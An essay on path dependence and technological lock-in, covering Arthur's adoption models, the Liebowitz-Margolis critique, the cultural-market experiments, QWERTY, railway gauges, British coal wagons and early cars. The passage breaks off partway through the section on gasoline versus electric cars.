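# Path dependence and technological lock-in, from the automobile to advanced AI

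## What path dependence and lock-in mean

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the history that led to it, and not only on present conditions. For example, drivers keep left in Britain and right in France. Nothing about either country's roads, cars or people today explains the difference, so the explanation has to come from earlier events. Lock-in is a stronger condition, a state that people can leave only with great expense or effort, or are very unlikely to leave.

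The terms path dependence and lock-in entered economics in the 1980s through the work of Paul David and W. Brian Arthur. David was an economic historian whose best-known example was the QWERTY typewriter keyboard, and Arthur worked from the mathematics of random processes. Douglas Puffert, an economic historian who surveyed the field, notes that David built on an older literature about industrial systems whose parts have to fit one another, while Arthur drew an analogy with positive feedback in the natural sciences. Arthur's central paper began in 1983 as a working paper at IIASA, a research institute near Vienna. According to IIASA, publication took six years and 14 rewrites. Scott Page, in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, counts more than 13,000 citations of it since. People now apply the terms to railway gauges, institutions and patterns of economic development.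 Writers on artificial intelligence use a related term, value lock-in, for an event after which powerful actors are very unlikely to hold values outside a narrow range.

### Persistence, irreversibility and inefficiency

Someone who calls a technology "locked in" may mean that it has lasted, that nobody can now get rid of it, or that it is worse than an alternative. Each claim can be true without the others, and much confusion comes from switching between them.

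Persistence alone is weak evidence of path dependence. Wheels have been round for thousands of years, but not because of a historical accident. The direction of clock hands is a better candidate. Some early clocks ran anticlockwise, but that convention disappeared after about 1550. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) presents one of them, the Uccello clock of 1433 in Florence cathedral, as a pure case of a discarded alternative. Reversing the convention now would require new clocks and new habits for everyone. The outcome is historical and nearly irreversible, but it is not inefficient, since nobody is worse off with clockwise hands.

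An old boiler is the opposite case. Suppose it costs 900 a year to run, while a new one would cost 600 a year to run and another 400 a year to pay for. The owner keeps the old boiler. It is inferior to new ones, but keeping it wastes nothing because replacing it would cost 100 more a year. Puffert calls this the most trivial form of path dependence, since it can last no longer than the equipment.

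Suppose everyone in an office uses an awkward piece of software and would prefer another, but nobody has said so. A single meeting would fix the problem. This is *remediable inefficiency*, an inferior outcome that people could replace at a cost smaller than the gain. If switching would instead cost more than it gained, the staff may have good reason to regret the original choice but no reason to change it today. Much of the dispute over path dependence is about whether this second case counts as inefficiency.

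### What holds a choice in place

Several mechanisms can make an early choice persist. Two of them make an option more attractive as more people adopt it, an effect Arthur called increasing returns to adoption.

One cause of lock-in is the network effect. A newcomer to a group of friends who has no preference among messaging apps joins the one the group already uses, which makes it slightly more useful to everyone else. Another cause is learning by use. A bakery's hundredth batch of rye bread is better than its first, so a customer who compares it with a rival's first sourdough is comparing practice as much as recipes. Arthur mentions supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once real designs had been flown for a while.

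If learning by use makes a technology's quality depend partly on how many people chose it, an abandoned rival's poor performance is weak evidence of what it could have become. Liebowitz and Margolis, the most persistent critics of path dependence, reply in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that claims about what the rival could have become are impossible to refute, and therefore useless as examples, because nobody knows what engineers would have learned by developing it. Both points seem right, so arguments about abandoned technologies are rarely settled.

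Technical interrelatedness works differently, because each new part must fit the parts already in use. A household whose kettle breaks buys one whose plug fits the wall socket, and an electrician who replaces the socket installs one that fits the kettle's plug. Every part is eventually replaced, but never all at once, so the plug keeps its shape. Puffert explains the survival of railway gauges this way. Where someone can make a cheap adapter, switching is much less difficult.

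Sunk cost is money or effort that cannot be recovered by changing course, as with the boiler. It can favor keeping old equipment without any error of reasoning. The owner compares the running cost of the old equipment with the full cost of the new, and the old equipment has an advantage because its purchase price is gone either way.

Switching can also be hard to coordinate. Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive at about the same time and drivers may pick either side of the road. At first, drivers use both sides. Once one side gets far enough ahead, perhaps because of where a few traffic lights are placed or because a dog runs into the road, the remaining drivers adopt it too. A small payment to individual drivers to change sides would then achieve nothing, because anyone who changed alone would face oncoming traffic. All the drivers have to switch together, and the effort of arranging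 this is part of the switching cost, along with the price of new equipment.

Finally, some people gain from the existing arrangement and defend it. A driver who paid a lot for a taxi licence will oppose a law that lets anyone carry passengers for hire, even if he agrees that passengers would benefit. Liebowitz and Margolis cite a related observation by the economist Oliver Williamson that people may deliberately make redistributive arrangements hard to change, to hold the parties to a political bargain.

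The mechanisms are stronger in combination. In his early articles, as Puffert summarizes them, David required three conditions: parts that must fit together, increasing returns from a common technique, and investments that are hard to reverse. Durable investments make switching expensive. Because the parts must fit together and sharing a technique brings benefits, users can't switch the cheap way, by replacing things one at a time as they wear out.

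### How a small lead takes a market

Arthur's 1989 article contains a model that anyone can work through by hand. Firms are replacing an obsolete machine, and two new technologies, A and B, are available. Each firm keeps its old machine until it dies, then has to pick A or B at once, and stays with that choice for good. Half the firms, which Arthur labels type R, have a natural preference for A; the other half, type S, prefer B. A firm gets 10 from its favourite or 8 from the other, plus 0.1 for every earlier adoption of whichever technology it picks. With *a* firms already using A and *b* using B, the payoffs are:

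| | Choosing A | Choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| R firm | 10 + 0.1*a* | 8 + 0.1*b* |
| S firm | 8 + 0.1*a* | 10 + 0.1*b* |

Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can promote it or cut its price. Which type of firm comes next depends on when old machines break down, and an outside observer doesn't know when that will happen. Arthur calls these "historical small events". He defines them as events the observer doesn't know about, so they need not be random.

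At first, every firm chooses the technology it prefers. An S firm chooses A instead of B when 8 + 0.1*a* exceeds 10 + 0.1*b*, which happens when A's lead, *a* − *b*, exceeds 20. At a lead of exactly 20 the firm is indifferent, and we assume it still chooses B. Once the lead reaches 21, S firms join R firms in choosing A, and every later adoption adds to A's lead. A lead of 21 for B locks in B in the same way. The threshold of 20 is the gap in taste, 2, divided by the bonus per adopter, 0.1, so doubling the bonus would halve the threshold.

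Between those limits the lead moves like the winnings of a gambler tossing a fair coin, up one for each R firm and down one for each S firm. Write *p*(*d*) for the chance that A takes the market when it leads by *d*. The next firm is equally likely to be of either type, so *p*(*d*) must be the average of *p*(*d* + 1) and *p*(*d* − 1). Only a straight line has that property, and this one runs from 0 at *d* = −21 to 1 at *d* = 21:

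*p*(*d*) = (*d* + 21) / 42

When the two technologies are level, A's chance of winning is one half. With an early lead of 10 adopters, it is 31/42, or about 74%. A single extra adopter raises A's chance by 1/42, a little over two percentage points, and the three-hundredth adopter changes it as much as the third, provided the contest is still open. So the model gives the very first events no special weight. Accidents accumulate until one technology is locked in, after which they no longer affect the outcome.

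Without the 0.1 feedback, each type always buys its favourite, so the shares settle near fifty-fifty whatever the order of arrival. If popularity is a disadvantage, as when dams become more expensive because the good sites have gone, adopters drift towards whichever technology is behind, and the shares again even out. Theorists call such processes *ergodic*, meaning that different histories lead to the same long-run result. With increasing returns the process is not ergodic. An observer who knows every payoff in the table can predict that one technology will take the whole market, but not which one.

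A modest subsidy also stops working after the threshold. Before it, a tiny subsidy could have tipped the market toward B. When A leads by 100, an S firm needs a subsidy of more than 8 before it will take B, an R firm needs more than 12, and both figures rise with every further sale.

The result depends on assumptions that real markets may not meet. Arthur points out that the benefits of experience may run out, so that the returns to adoption level off at a different height for each technology. Both technologies can then survive side by side. The market may also be too small for lock-in. If the two technologies start even, lock-in takes 441 adoptions on average in the model, so a market with a hundred buyers would usually end before it occurred.

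This model also has no inefficiency, because the two technologies are symmetric and society as a whole does equally well with either. The S firms, however, would have preferred the other outcome. Puffert thinks this alone makes path dependence worth studying, because it determines who gains and who loses even when the total is the same.

### When everyone picks the worse technology

Arthur changed the numbers to produce an inferior outcome. All firms are now alike. Technology A returns 10 + 0.1*n* and B returns 4 + 0.3*n*, where *n* is the number of firms that have already adopted that technology. The first firm compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4 and also chooses A. Every later firm does the same, because A's return rises with each adoption while B's stays at 4.

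If *N* firms all choose A, their total payoff is 10*N* + 0.05*N*(*N* − 1). If they had all chosen B, it would be 4*N* + 0.15*N*(*N* − 1). The two totals are equal at 61 firms, and beyond that B's is larger. For a hundred firms, the total is 1,495 with A and 1,885 with B, so the group misses an outcome worth about a quarter more even though each firm chose sensibly.

This second example is not path dependent in the strict sense. The firms are identical, so changing the order in which they choose has no effect, and A always wins. Liebowitz and Margolis report that Arthur said this too. His first model therefore has path dependence and lock-in without inefficiency, while his second has lock-in and inefficiency, but accident plays no role. Inferring one of these properties from another requires further argument.

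Liebowitz and Margolis challenge the most artificial part of the second example. They argue that if technology B is really worth so much more in the end, somebody has an incentive to get it started. Suppose B has an owner, perhaps through a patent, and nobody has yet adopted A. To match the 10 that A offers, the owner must add 6 to the first adopter's payoff, 5.7 to the second's, 5.4 to the third's and so on, until the twenty-first adopter needs nothing. These subsidies total 63 units, plus a small amount to break the ties. Later adopters would choose B without a subsidy. With a hundred adopters in all, the owner could in principle charge the later ones up to 948 in total and still leave each of them as well off as the first user of A, so a well-informed owner would be unlikely to overlook the investment.

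Their own example is about land. Two sites compete for firms that benefit from being near one another, and the landowner at each can offer low rents to early arrivals and recover the money from later ones. The owner of the inferior site has less to spend on this, because the site will generate less wealth. For a hundred entrants, Liebowitz and Margolis put the budgets at 1,450 for the inferior site, A, and 2,090 for the better one, B. The figure for B appears to be a mistake, since its column in Arthur's table adds up to 1,750, but B's budget is still the larger.

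Liebowitz and Margolis also find a gap in Arthur's model. If payoffs depend only on earlier adoptions, every firm would like to wait for others to go first, so it is unclear why anyone would adopt at all. Arthur avoids this problem by assuming that firms must choose when their old machine wears out. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that in a real market some owner has to reward early adopters, and can use the same reward to steer them to the better technology.

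This argument refutes the idea that increasing returns *inevitably* produce bad outcomes, but it assumes that B has an owner who has the money to start it and knows that its payoff will rise three times as fast as A's. Some conventions, such as driving on the left, have no owner. Delay also raises the cost of starting B, from 63 to about 140 if 30 firms have already adopted A.

### The three degrees, and the argument about foresight

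Liebowitz and Margolis sort path dependence into three degrees and illustrate them with the contest between two home video formats of the 1970s, VHS and Sony's Betamax.

In *first-degree* path dependence, history determines the outcome but does no harm. The success of VHS over Betamax would be an example if the two formats had been equally good. *Second-degree* path dependence covers choices that were reasonable at the time but look mistaken later. VHS would be an example of this if Betamax had turned out to be much better and buyers could not have known that when they chose. People may regret such an outcome, and it may be costly to change, but Liebowitz and Margolis deny that it is inefficient in any meaningful sense, given what people knew at the time. In *third-degree* path dependence, people fail to get a better outcome that is or was both known and attainable, so a remediable inefficiency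 persists. Liebowitz and Margolis hold that only this third kind conflicts with standard economics, that it requires an implausible mixture of knowledge and passivity, and that nobody has documented a convincing case.

The actual history of video recorders is part of their evidence. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975, with tapes that ran for one hour. VHS machines reached American shops in the summer of 1977 and could record for four hours. Within months they were outselling Betamax, which by 1983 had 12% of the world market. A two-year lead did not save a format whose tapes were too short for what people wanted to record. In terms of Arthur's model, Betamax had not yet reached the threshold, and its rival had a real advantage and a determined sponsor. The case is good evidence that early leads can fail, but weaker evidence against lock-in itself, because the market later went almost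 entirely to one format, as one would expect with increasing returns. Puffert thinks the episode shows that path dependence and purposeful competition can go together.

His main reply is that people may lack foresight. The examples that interest historians usually involve new technologies in untested markets, where suppliers and buyers may believe that A will continue to yield more, so the owner of B has no reason to spend the 63 units. Puffert points out that the economist Kenneth Arrow had already described Arthur's approach as applying to cases of limited information, and that David had warned in 1987 that lock-in may come too soon, before anyone knows the payoffs of the different paths. On this account, an inferior outcome can last because people made the best choices they could with the information they had.

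Liebowitz and Margolis would classify all this as second-degree path dependence, which doesn't threaten their position. To that extent the disagreement is about terminology. Both sides accept that people can end up with arrangements that they regret and that are costly to change. The critics treat the cost of switching like any other cost, so an outcome that is too expensive to replace is efficient by definition. This is a sound way to decide whether to switch now, but it doesn't show how much the original choice mattered, which is important to anyone about to make such a choice.

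David responds more combatively in the abstract of *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* (1997), where he describes path dependence as neither necessary nor sufficient for market failure and rejects the three degrees as a guide to historical work. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), he argues that to show a process was path dependent, a historian needs to find a juncture with several distinct ways forward, each stable enough that people who took it would not soon drift back to a common one. The historian must then show that nobody selected the path by weighing the consequences that now seem important. Whether the result was inefficient is a separate question.

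David also accuses the sceptics of circularity. They argue that a large enough loss would have tempted somebody to repair it, so the absence of a repair shows that the loss is small. But this assumes that markets correct such losses, which is the point in dispute. David adds that once a historian has shown that network effects or learning were at work, economic theory offers no presumption that the market found the best option, and the burden of proof should fall on those who say that it did. This last step goes too far, because the lack of a presumption that an outcome is efficient does not create a presumption that it is inefficient.

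David's most useful suggestion is that an estimate of what an early choice cost should include every patch later made to the flawed system, even those on machines since scrapped. Each patch may be worth its price when the alternative is to start again, but looking only at how well the system works at the end leaves out all this spending. His example was the "millennium bug", the failure of old software to cope with dates after 1999, on which he expected firms and governments to spend some $300 billion.

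### Running history more than once

All these arguments are hard to test because history happens only once, so we cannot tell whether a winner owes its position to luck or merit. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, the sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) got around this problem by building a small market and running several copies of it in parallel.

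They set up a website where visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download any they liked. In two successive experiments between October 2004 and March 2005, 14,341 people took part, most of them recruited through a website popular with American teenagers. The software randomly assigned a fifth of visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of bands and songs. It assigned the rest to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song, counting only downloads in their own world. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. In each experiment, about 700 people passed through each world and about 1,400 through the independent group. The researchers could then split the independent group randomly in half to see how much two audiences differ by chance alone.

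The second experiment made the download counts harder to ignore. The first had arranged the songs in a grid in random order, while the second ranked them in a single column with the most popular at the top. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report that in the first experiment, visitors who saw the counts had about a 20% chance of listening to the most popular song and a 7% chance of listening to a song of average popularity. In the second, those chances were almost 50% for the most popular song and about 5% for a song in the middle of the list.

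Success was more unequal in every world where people could see the download counts. The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 when one song has them all. The coefficient ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 in the eight worlds of the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in those of the second. It was 0.19 for the second experiment's independent group.

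More important for path dependence, different songs became hits in different worlds, even though the worlds had the same songs, the same starting point and interchangeable audiences. A song's share of downloads varied more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group, and in both experiments the difference was too large to put down to chance. The evidence that stronger social influence makes results less predictable is weaker. Unpredictability rose by about half from the first experiment to the second, but Salganik and Watts concede that the rise falls just short of the usual standard of significance. The audience also changed, from 36% female in the first experiment to 74% in the second, though Salganik and colleagues doubt that this mattered much.

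A song's appeal, which the researchers measured by its popularity in the independent group, also affected its success. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible, so early differences grew within limits. The experiment did not involve lock-in in the full sense, because no visitor had invested anything in an earlier choice or had to switch. It isolates the first half of Arthur's account, the growth of accidental leads, and observes how ordinary people behave where Arthur made assumptions.

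A repeat of the experiment with 2,930 mostly older and more international participants produced similar inequality but somewhat less unpredictability. The new participants listened to about seven songs each, roughly twice as many as before, and Salganik and Watts suspect that the results were less unpredictable because fewer good songs went unheard.

In an experiment reported in *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts also used deliberate deception, inverting the songs' true popularity and letting 12,207 participants continue from there. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but the inverted order did not sustain itself across the market as a whole.

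## Keyboards and railway gauges

Typists who change keyboards have to unlearn old habits, unlike participants in the music experiments, who could choose a different song without unlearning anything. A skill learned on one arrangement of keys is little use on another. The standard arrangement, named QWERTY after the first six letters of its top row, made path dependence famous among economists and then became the critics' main target. Much of the argument is about the evidence on why QWERTY won and whether typists would be better off with another arrangement.

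### How QWERTY won

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) begins with Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The letters in his machine sat on metal arms called typebars, which swung up to strike the paper from below, where the typist couldn't see it. Typebars struck in quick succession tended to jam. Every later keystroke then printed the stuck letter again, and the typist found out only on lifting the carriage. Over the next six years, Sholes rearranged his alphabetical keyboard by trial and error to reduce the jams. The arms maker Remington took over manufacture in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout, putting every letter of TYPE WRITER in the top row so that a salesman could type the name quickly.

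QWERTY's early lead was tiny. David estimates that the United States had not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and by then other designs had avoided the jamming problem. The Hammond and the Blickensderfer had no typebars and came with an "Ideal" keyboard, whose main row, DHIATENSOR, had ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s American manufacturers were converging on QWERTY, and in the following decade the makers of machines without typebars began to offer it too.

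David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s. Typing schools and manuals taught it first for Remington's keyboard. Offices wanted typewriters that trained typists could use, and learners wanted the layout that most offices had, so each group's choice reinforced the other's. Employers had little reason to retrain anybody on a different layout, since a typist could take the skill to another firm. The new designs had made it cheap for manufacturers to rearrange the keys, while retraining typists became more expensive as their number grew, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

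### Whether the Dvorak keyboard was better

The best-known alternative to QWERTY is the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey designed in the 1930s. David cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that retraining a group of typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. He also quoted an Apple advertisement that promised typing "20-40% faster". On this evidence, he argued that competition had driven the industry to settle too early on QWERTY, which he called the wrong system.

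In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis examined the records of typing experiments and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. In *Typing Errors*, a 1996 article in *Reason* magazine, they objected more broadly that the strong version of path dependence implies that markets cannot be trusted.

Their criticism of the Navy study is damaging. In a posting preserved at Yarchive, they point out that the two groups of typists were not comparable and that the researchers measured them differently. The study compared the Dvorak group's typing speed on the first and last days of training, but it compared the QWERTY group's average speed over the first four days with its average over the last four. Averaging raises the starting speed of anyone who is improving and lowers the final speed, so it would have understated the QWERTY typists' progress. (The posting says the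 method put the Dvorak group at a disadvantage, which looks like a slip.) Dvorak himself apparently helped oversee the research, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*.

In 1956 Earle Strong ran a fairer test for the US government's General Services Administration. *Dvorak keyboard layout*, an unsigned web page, describes how he retrained a group of QWERTY typists on Dvorak until they regained their old speed, which took 100 hours. He then gave them further training alongside QWERTY typists of equal ability. The Dvorak group showed no advantage, and Strong recommended more training on QWERTY instead. Dvorak's supporters reply that Liebowitz and Margolis are biased and left out relevant facts about Strong. Even so, giving both groups the same extra practice clearly improved on the Navy's method, because almost anyone types faster after more training.

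Estimates of Dvorak's advantage are now much smaller than those David relied on. Liebowitz and Margolis cite ergonomic studies that found an advantage of at most 2 to 6%. Puffert prefers a figure of about 10% from Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics who drew on several later studies.

As a rough calculation, suppose a typist gives up 100 hours of work to retrain and then types 5% faster. She needs 2,000 hours of typing, about a year of full-time work, to make up the lost output. With a 10% gain she needs 1,000 hours, and with a 2% gain she needs 5,000. A young full-time typist might benefit overall, but an employer who expected her to leave would not pay for the training. She might also have gained as much speed from 100 hours of extra practice on QWERTY. Puffert accepts the critics' conclusion that the cost of switching exceeds the benefit.

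### What survives of David's account

Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, argue that QWERTY was a near-optimal solution to jamming. The early Remington had a ring of 44 typebars, 26 of them for letters, so some letters had to be on adjacent typebars. Sholes could choose neighbours that rarely occur together in English, such as F and V. Kay tested this on the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*. Letters on adjacent typebars occurred together 146 times with QWERTY, about once every thousand words, and would have done so 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout on the same machine.

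Galbraith and Kay conclude that QWERTY was good design and clever business strategy, and that economists should stop using it as an example of path dependence. The evidence for deliberate strategy is thin. Galbraith and Kay searched about 600 letters and other documents belonging to Sholes's partner, James Densmore, and found hardly any discussion of the keyboard. They attribute this to trade secrecy, but the partners may simply have thought the layout unimportant. In November 1872, in the second letter he tried to write with the new arrangement, Densmore said he was already getting used to it and the change made little or no difference. Japanese researchers mentioned in Quartz's *The QWERTY keyboard was invented by a 19th century hustler* give more of the credit for the layout to telegraph operators.

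The jamming test is much stronger evidence, but it fits David's account. He also said that Sholes arranged the keys to prevent jams, and he argued that QWERTY took over the market just as better machines were removing that reason for it. If the layout was excellent for the machines of 1873, its survival on machines that cannot jam is, if anything, a clearer case of path dependence.

The critics also never addressed the typing schools, which are central to David's story. As Puffert points out, Liebowitz and Margolis attacked a popular tale that QWERTY succeeded because of a single typing contest, and showed that typists using other keyboards had won contests too. David had claimed only that the contest helped to prove the value of touch typing, which was then taught only for QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis suggest that manufacturers of other keyboards could have trained typists themselves,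 but offer no evidence that they did so in the years that mattered. They also infer that QWERTY must have been the most effective layout because manufacturers competed fiercely. That is plausible, but a manufacturer would equally have chosen QWERTY because typists already knew it.

So David's account of how QWERTY won is still credible, though not proven, and he was right that neither typists nor offices could easily switch without the other. His claim of a large loss is no longer credible. A 2009 experiment by Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan gives the sceptics some further support. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that they looked for lock-in to inferior products in a laboratory market and found none. But a laboratory session is too short for anyone to learn a skill like touch typing.

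Video recorders give better evidence than typewriters that suppliers can influence which standard wins. VHS overtook Sony's Betamax partly because its tapes were longer, but Puffert cites research by Michael Cusumano and colleagues that also credits its promoters' strategy. JVC shared VHS with several major competitors, and together they quickly built a large manufacturing capacity, while Sony had no major partner. Sony's short tapes were also a strategic choice, since it had preferred a more compact cassette. Once VHS was ahead, manufacturers and distributors backed it partly because they saw others doing so and expected it to become the standard. Video rental shops help to explain why Sony eventually withdrew Betamax, but not why it fell behind, because the rental market emerged only after VHS had a strong lead. This counts against Arthur's suggestion that the shops tipped the market by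 stocking more films on the leading format. Liebowitz and Margolis present substantial evidence that Betamax was not the better product for ordinary consumers.

### How a mining tramway set the railway gauge

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, is better documented than the keyboard and offers many separate cases to compare. *Path Dependence in Spatial Networks* (Puffert, 2001) traces the most common gauge, 4 ft 8.5 in, to the habits of one engineer, George Stephenson. In the 1810s he experimented with steam locomotives on coal lines near Newcastle, where the rails were 4 ft 8 in apart. He used that width for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, adding half an inch to give the wheels more room. The railway opened in 1830 and was the first line designed only for steam. His son Robert later told a parliamentary commission that his father had adopted the gauge already in use in his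 home region rather than proposing it himself. The rival team for the contract had wanted 5 ft 6 in.

Other lines joined the Liverpool and Manchester and copied its gauge so that trains could run through. Stephenson's pupils took the gauge to new regions, and engineers abroad accepted it as best practice or laid track to fit British locomotives. More than half of the world's railway routes now use it. Most railway engineers would choose a slightly wider gauge if they were starting again, but they don't think the gain would justify the cost of converting.

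Rival gauges appeared for reasons that made sense at the time. In the mid-1830s some locomotive builders found Stephenson's gauge too cramped for more powerful engines, and other engineers expected wider track to give a faster and smoother ride. Isambard Kingdom Brunel chose 7 ft for the Great Western Railway. By the 1860s engine design had improved, and narrow gauges became attractive in mountains because their tighter curves reduced the need for tunnels and bridges. The 4 ft 10 in gauge spread through Ohio by chance, because one railway there had bought a surplus locomotive built for it. Most early builders expected to serve only local traffic, so they saw little harm in using different gauges.

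Whether a country later corrected the mismatch depended largely on how soon it became a nuisance. The Netherlands and the German state of Baden converted their broad-gauge lines in the 1850s, when they wanted connections with their neighbours and had little track to change. Spain and Russia exchanged little traffic with the rest of Europe until their networks had grown large. By 2001, the estimated cost of converting Spain's network was $5 billion.

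Delay made Australia's railway gauge mismatch far more expensive to fix. New South Wales persuaded Victoria and South Australia to adopt a 5 ft 3 in gauge, then appointed a new chief engineer and switched to 4 ft 8.5 in. Victoria had already ordered equipment. Fixing the mismatch would have cost between £15,000 and £20,000 in 1853. The estimate was £2.4 million by 1897 and £12.1 million by 1913, and the colonies, later states, quarrelled over how to divide the cost.

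Puffert built a simulation to see why some networks end up with one gauge and others with several. In Arthur's model, adopters care about a technology's total number of users, but railway operators care most about the lines they can reach. The simulated continent is a square grid of 256 local lines, which open in random order. Each line's gauge depends on its engineers' preference for broad or narrow and on the benefit of matching the lines around it. Once all the lines are built, a line switches gauge if the extra benefit exceeds a cost of 10. The benefit is 1 for each direct neighbour with the same gauge and 0.08 for each line in the connected network of that gauge.

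In one run, the grid filled with a broad-gauge network of 160 lines and two narrow-gauge networks, one of 15 lines and one of 81. Leaving direct neighbours aside, a line in the smaller narrow network gained about 0.08 × (160 − 15) = 11.6 by converting, which was worth the cost. A line in the larger one would have gained only about 0.08 × (160 − 81) = 6.3. All 15 lines in the smaller network converted, but all except one of the 81 kept their gauge, and the break in gauge became permanent.

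Puffert then reran the same history with every line's preference shifted by 0.0001 towards the narrow gauge. This changed the gauge of only one line, but that line happened to join the two narrow networks, and the combined network grew so large that every broad-gauge line eventually converted to narrow. The model leaves out mountains and cities, so it cannot explain any particular country's railways, but it shows how one early decision can settle both the gauge and whether there is a single standard.

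### The conversion of the American South in 1886

By the early 1880s nearly all American track outside the South was standard gauge, while about 70% of Southern track was 5 ft. At the boundary, workers lifted each freight car with a steam hoist and exchanged its wheel assemblies. The mismatched cars then had to run slowly and could tip over on curves. No railway could solve this problem by converting alone. A railway on the edge of the region would only have moved the break in gauge to the other end of its line, and one in the interior would have cut itself off from its neighbours.

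The southern railways converted together because they were already organized as a cartel. *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility* (Gross, 2019) describes how the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which existed to keep freight prices up, discussed the gauge problem at its convention in July 1885. The following February, its railways agreed to convert on 31 May and 1 June 1886. They chose a gauge of 4 ft 9 in, which was close enough for standard trains to use and matched the Pennsylvania Railroad, an important connection.

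C. H. Hudson, who took part, explains the method in Scientific American's *The Change of Gauge of Southern Railroads in 1886*. Only one rail had to move, by 3 inches. Beforehand, workers pulled out about two-thirds of the spikes on the rail's inner side and drove new ones where the rail would come to rest. On the day of the change, they pulled the remaining spikes, pushed the rail across and fastened it. A typical crew had six men pulling spikes, four moving rails, twelve driving spikes and two pushing the cars and carrying water. Most started at about 3:30 in the morning, and one gang converted 5 miles in 5 hours and 10 minutes. Some companies offered prizes for finishing early, which Hudson thought unwise because the men pulled too many spikes beforehand and put in too few afterwards.

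Gross counts about 13,000 miles of converted track, using an annual railway directory. Hudson estimated 14,500 miles, and Ties' *The Days They Changed the Gauge* (1966) gives 11,500. The two-day change followed months of preparation. Hudson's company had practised on a quiet 100-mile line in April, and the railways together had to alter about 1,800 locomotives and 45,000 cars. By Hudson's totals in Scientific American, the whole conversion cost about $1.33 million, including only about $140,000 for track labour on the day of the change.

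The conversion was cheap for what it achieved. One railway, the Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific, spent about 1.6 times the direct annual cost of its breaks of gauge, so the work would have paid for itself in under two years. The Southern gauge had been locked in mainly because it was hard to get all the railways to switch at once.

Gross thinks the conversion might not have happened at that time or on that scale without the cartel, which gave the railways a place to agree and kept prices high enough to recover the cost. On the shorter of the 52 routes he studied, the railways' share of traffic rose from 40% to 56% as freight moved from steamships to rail. Customers benefited less, since freight prices did not fall, and he found no effect on total shipments. Other American railways had connected lines of different gauges without a price-fixing cartel. In 1866 two companies paid a railway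 in Ontario to lay a third rail for standard-gauge trains, and in 1869 the Pennsylvania Railroad leased three routes across Ohio and narrowed them. In each case, someone who would benefit from the connection could pay for it or organize it.

### Britain's coal wagons

British railways carried coal in small, old-fashioned wagons until the middle of the twentieth century. In 1915 the economist Thorstein Veblen mocked them as "silly little bobtailed carriages" and blamed their survival on the tracks, terminals and sidings built around them. The wagons are probably the best candidate for a seriously inefficient path-dependent outcome, though historians disagree about that too.

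In the 1990s, Van Vleck defended the small wagons, arguing that they let coal users take small deliveries when needed and that larger wagons would have required more carting by road, which was expensive. Peter Scott replied in *The efficiency of Britain's silly little bobtailed coal wagons* (1999) and *Path dependence and Britain's "coal wagon problem"* (2001). According to Puffert's summary of Scott's evidence, few users benefited from small deliveries, and the wagons had antiquated brakes and lubrication and were often in poor condition. Scott estimated that modern, larger wagons under railway control would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year on the investment. Van Vleck estimated much smaller savings, largely because she assumed that wagon ownership and regulations would not change.

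The main obstacle was that collieries owned many of the wagons. This had suited both sides in the mid-nineteenth century, and the law protected wagon owners from exploitation by the railways. By the early twentieth century, the same rules obliged a railway either to carry even antiquated wagons at set rates or to pay their owners heavy compensation. Compensation made replacement expensive for the railways, but it was only a transfer of money and used up none of the country's resources. The railways would also have saved little until most of the old wagons had gone, so no company could profit by starting on its own. After the Second World War the government nationalized both the railways and the mines, and replacement soon followed.

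Liebowitz and Margolis say nobody has documented a case of remediable inefficiency. Whether this was one depends on what it would have cost to change the ownership rules earlier, which Scott did not estimate. Puffert thinks the wagons probably meet the critics' test. If they don't, he argues, the critics are wrong to dismiss such cases, because losses of this size matter even when changing the rules would have cost too much.

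## Gasoline and electric cars

In 1900, when the US Census Bureau first counted the country's output of motor vehicles, gasoline cars came third. Rhodes (2014), in *Car Wars*, reports that 109 manufacturers had built 1,681 steam cars, 1,575 electric cars and 936 gasoline cars. A decade later gasoline dominated the market. This contest is a harder test of path dependence than the keyboard or the railway gauge, because the three kinds of car differed in ways that mattered a good deal to drivers, and gasoline may have won because it was best.

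### The market in 1900

Engineers had decades of experience with steam, which already powered ships and trains. Steam cars were quiet and strong, according to *Lack of Infrastructure Killed Early Electric Car* (2021), a blog post, but they needed water often and the early ones took a few minutes to warm up. Electric cars were clean, quiet and easy to start. They were also slow, struggled on hills and took hours to recharge. Gasoline cars were faster than electric ones and could go much further, but they were noisy and smelly, and starting the engine with a hand crank was hard work and sometimes dangerous.

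Gasoline's advantages were hard to see at the time. Most cars made short trips in cities, where horse-drawn traffic left little room for speed, and the roads outside cities were terrible. Electric streetcars had spread through American cities since 1888, and many people expected road vehicles to become electric too. David Kirsch, who wrote *The Electric Vehicle and the Burden of History*, told Rhodes that leading engineers in 1900 would probably have predicted a battery breakthrough, electric cars everywhere, and a gasoline share that never exceeded 2% of the market.

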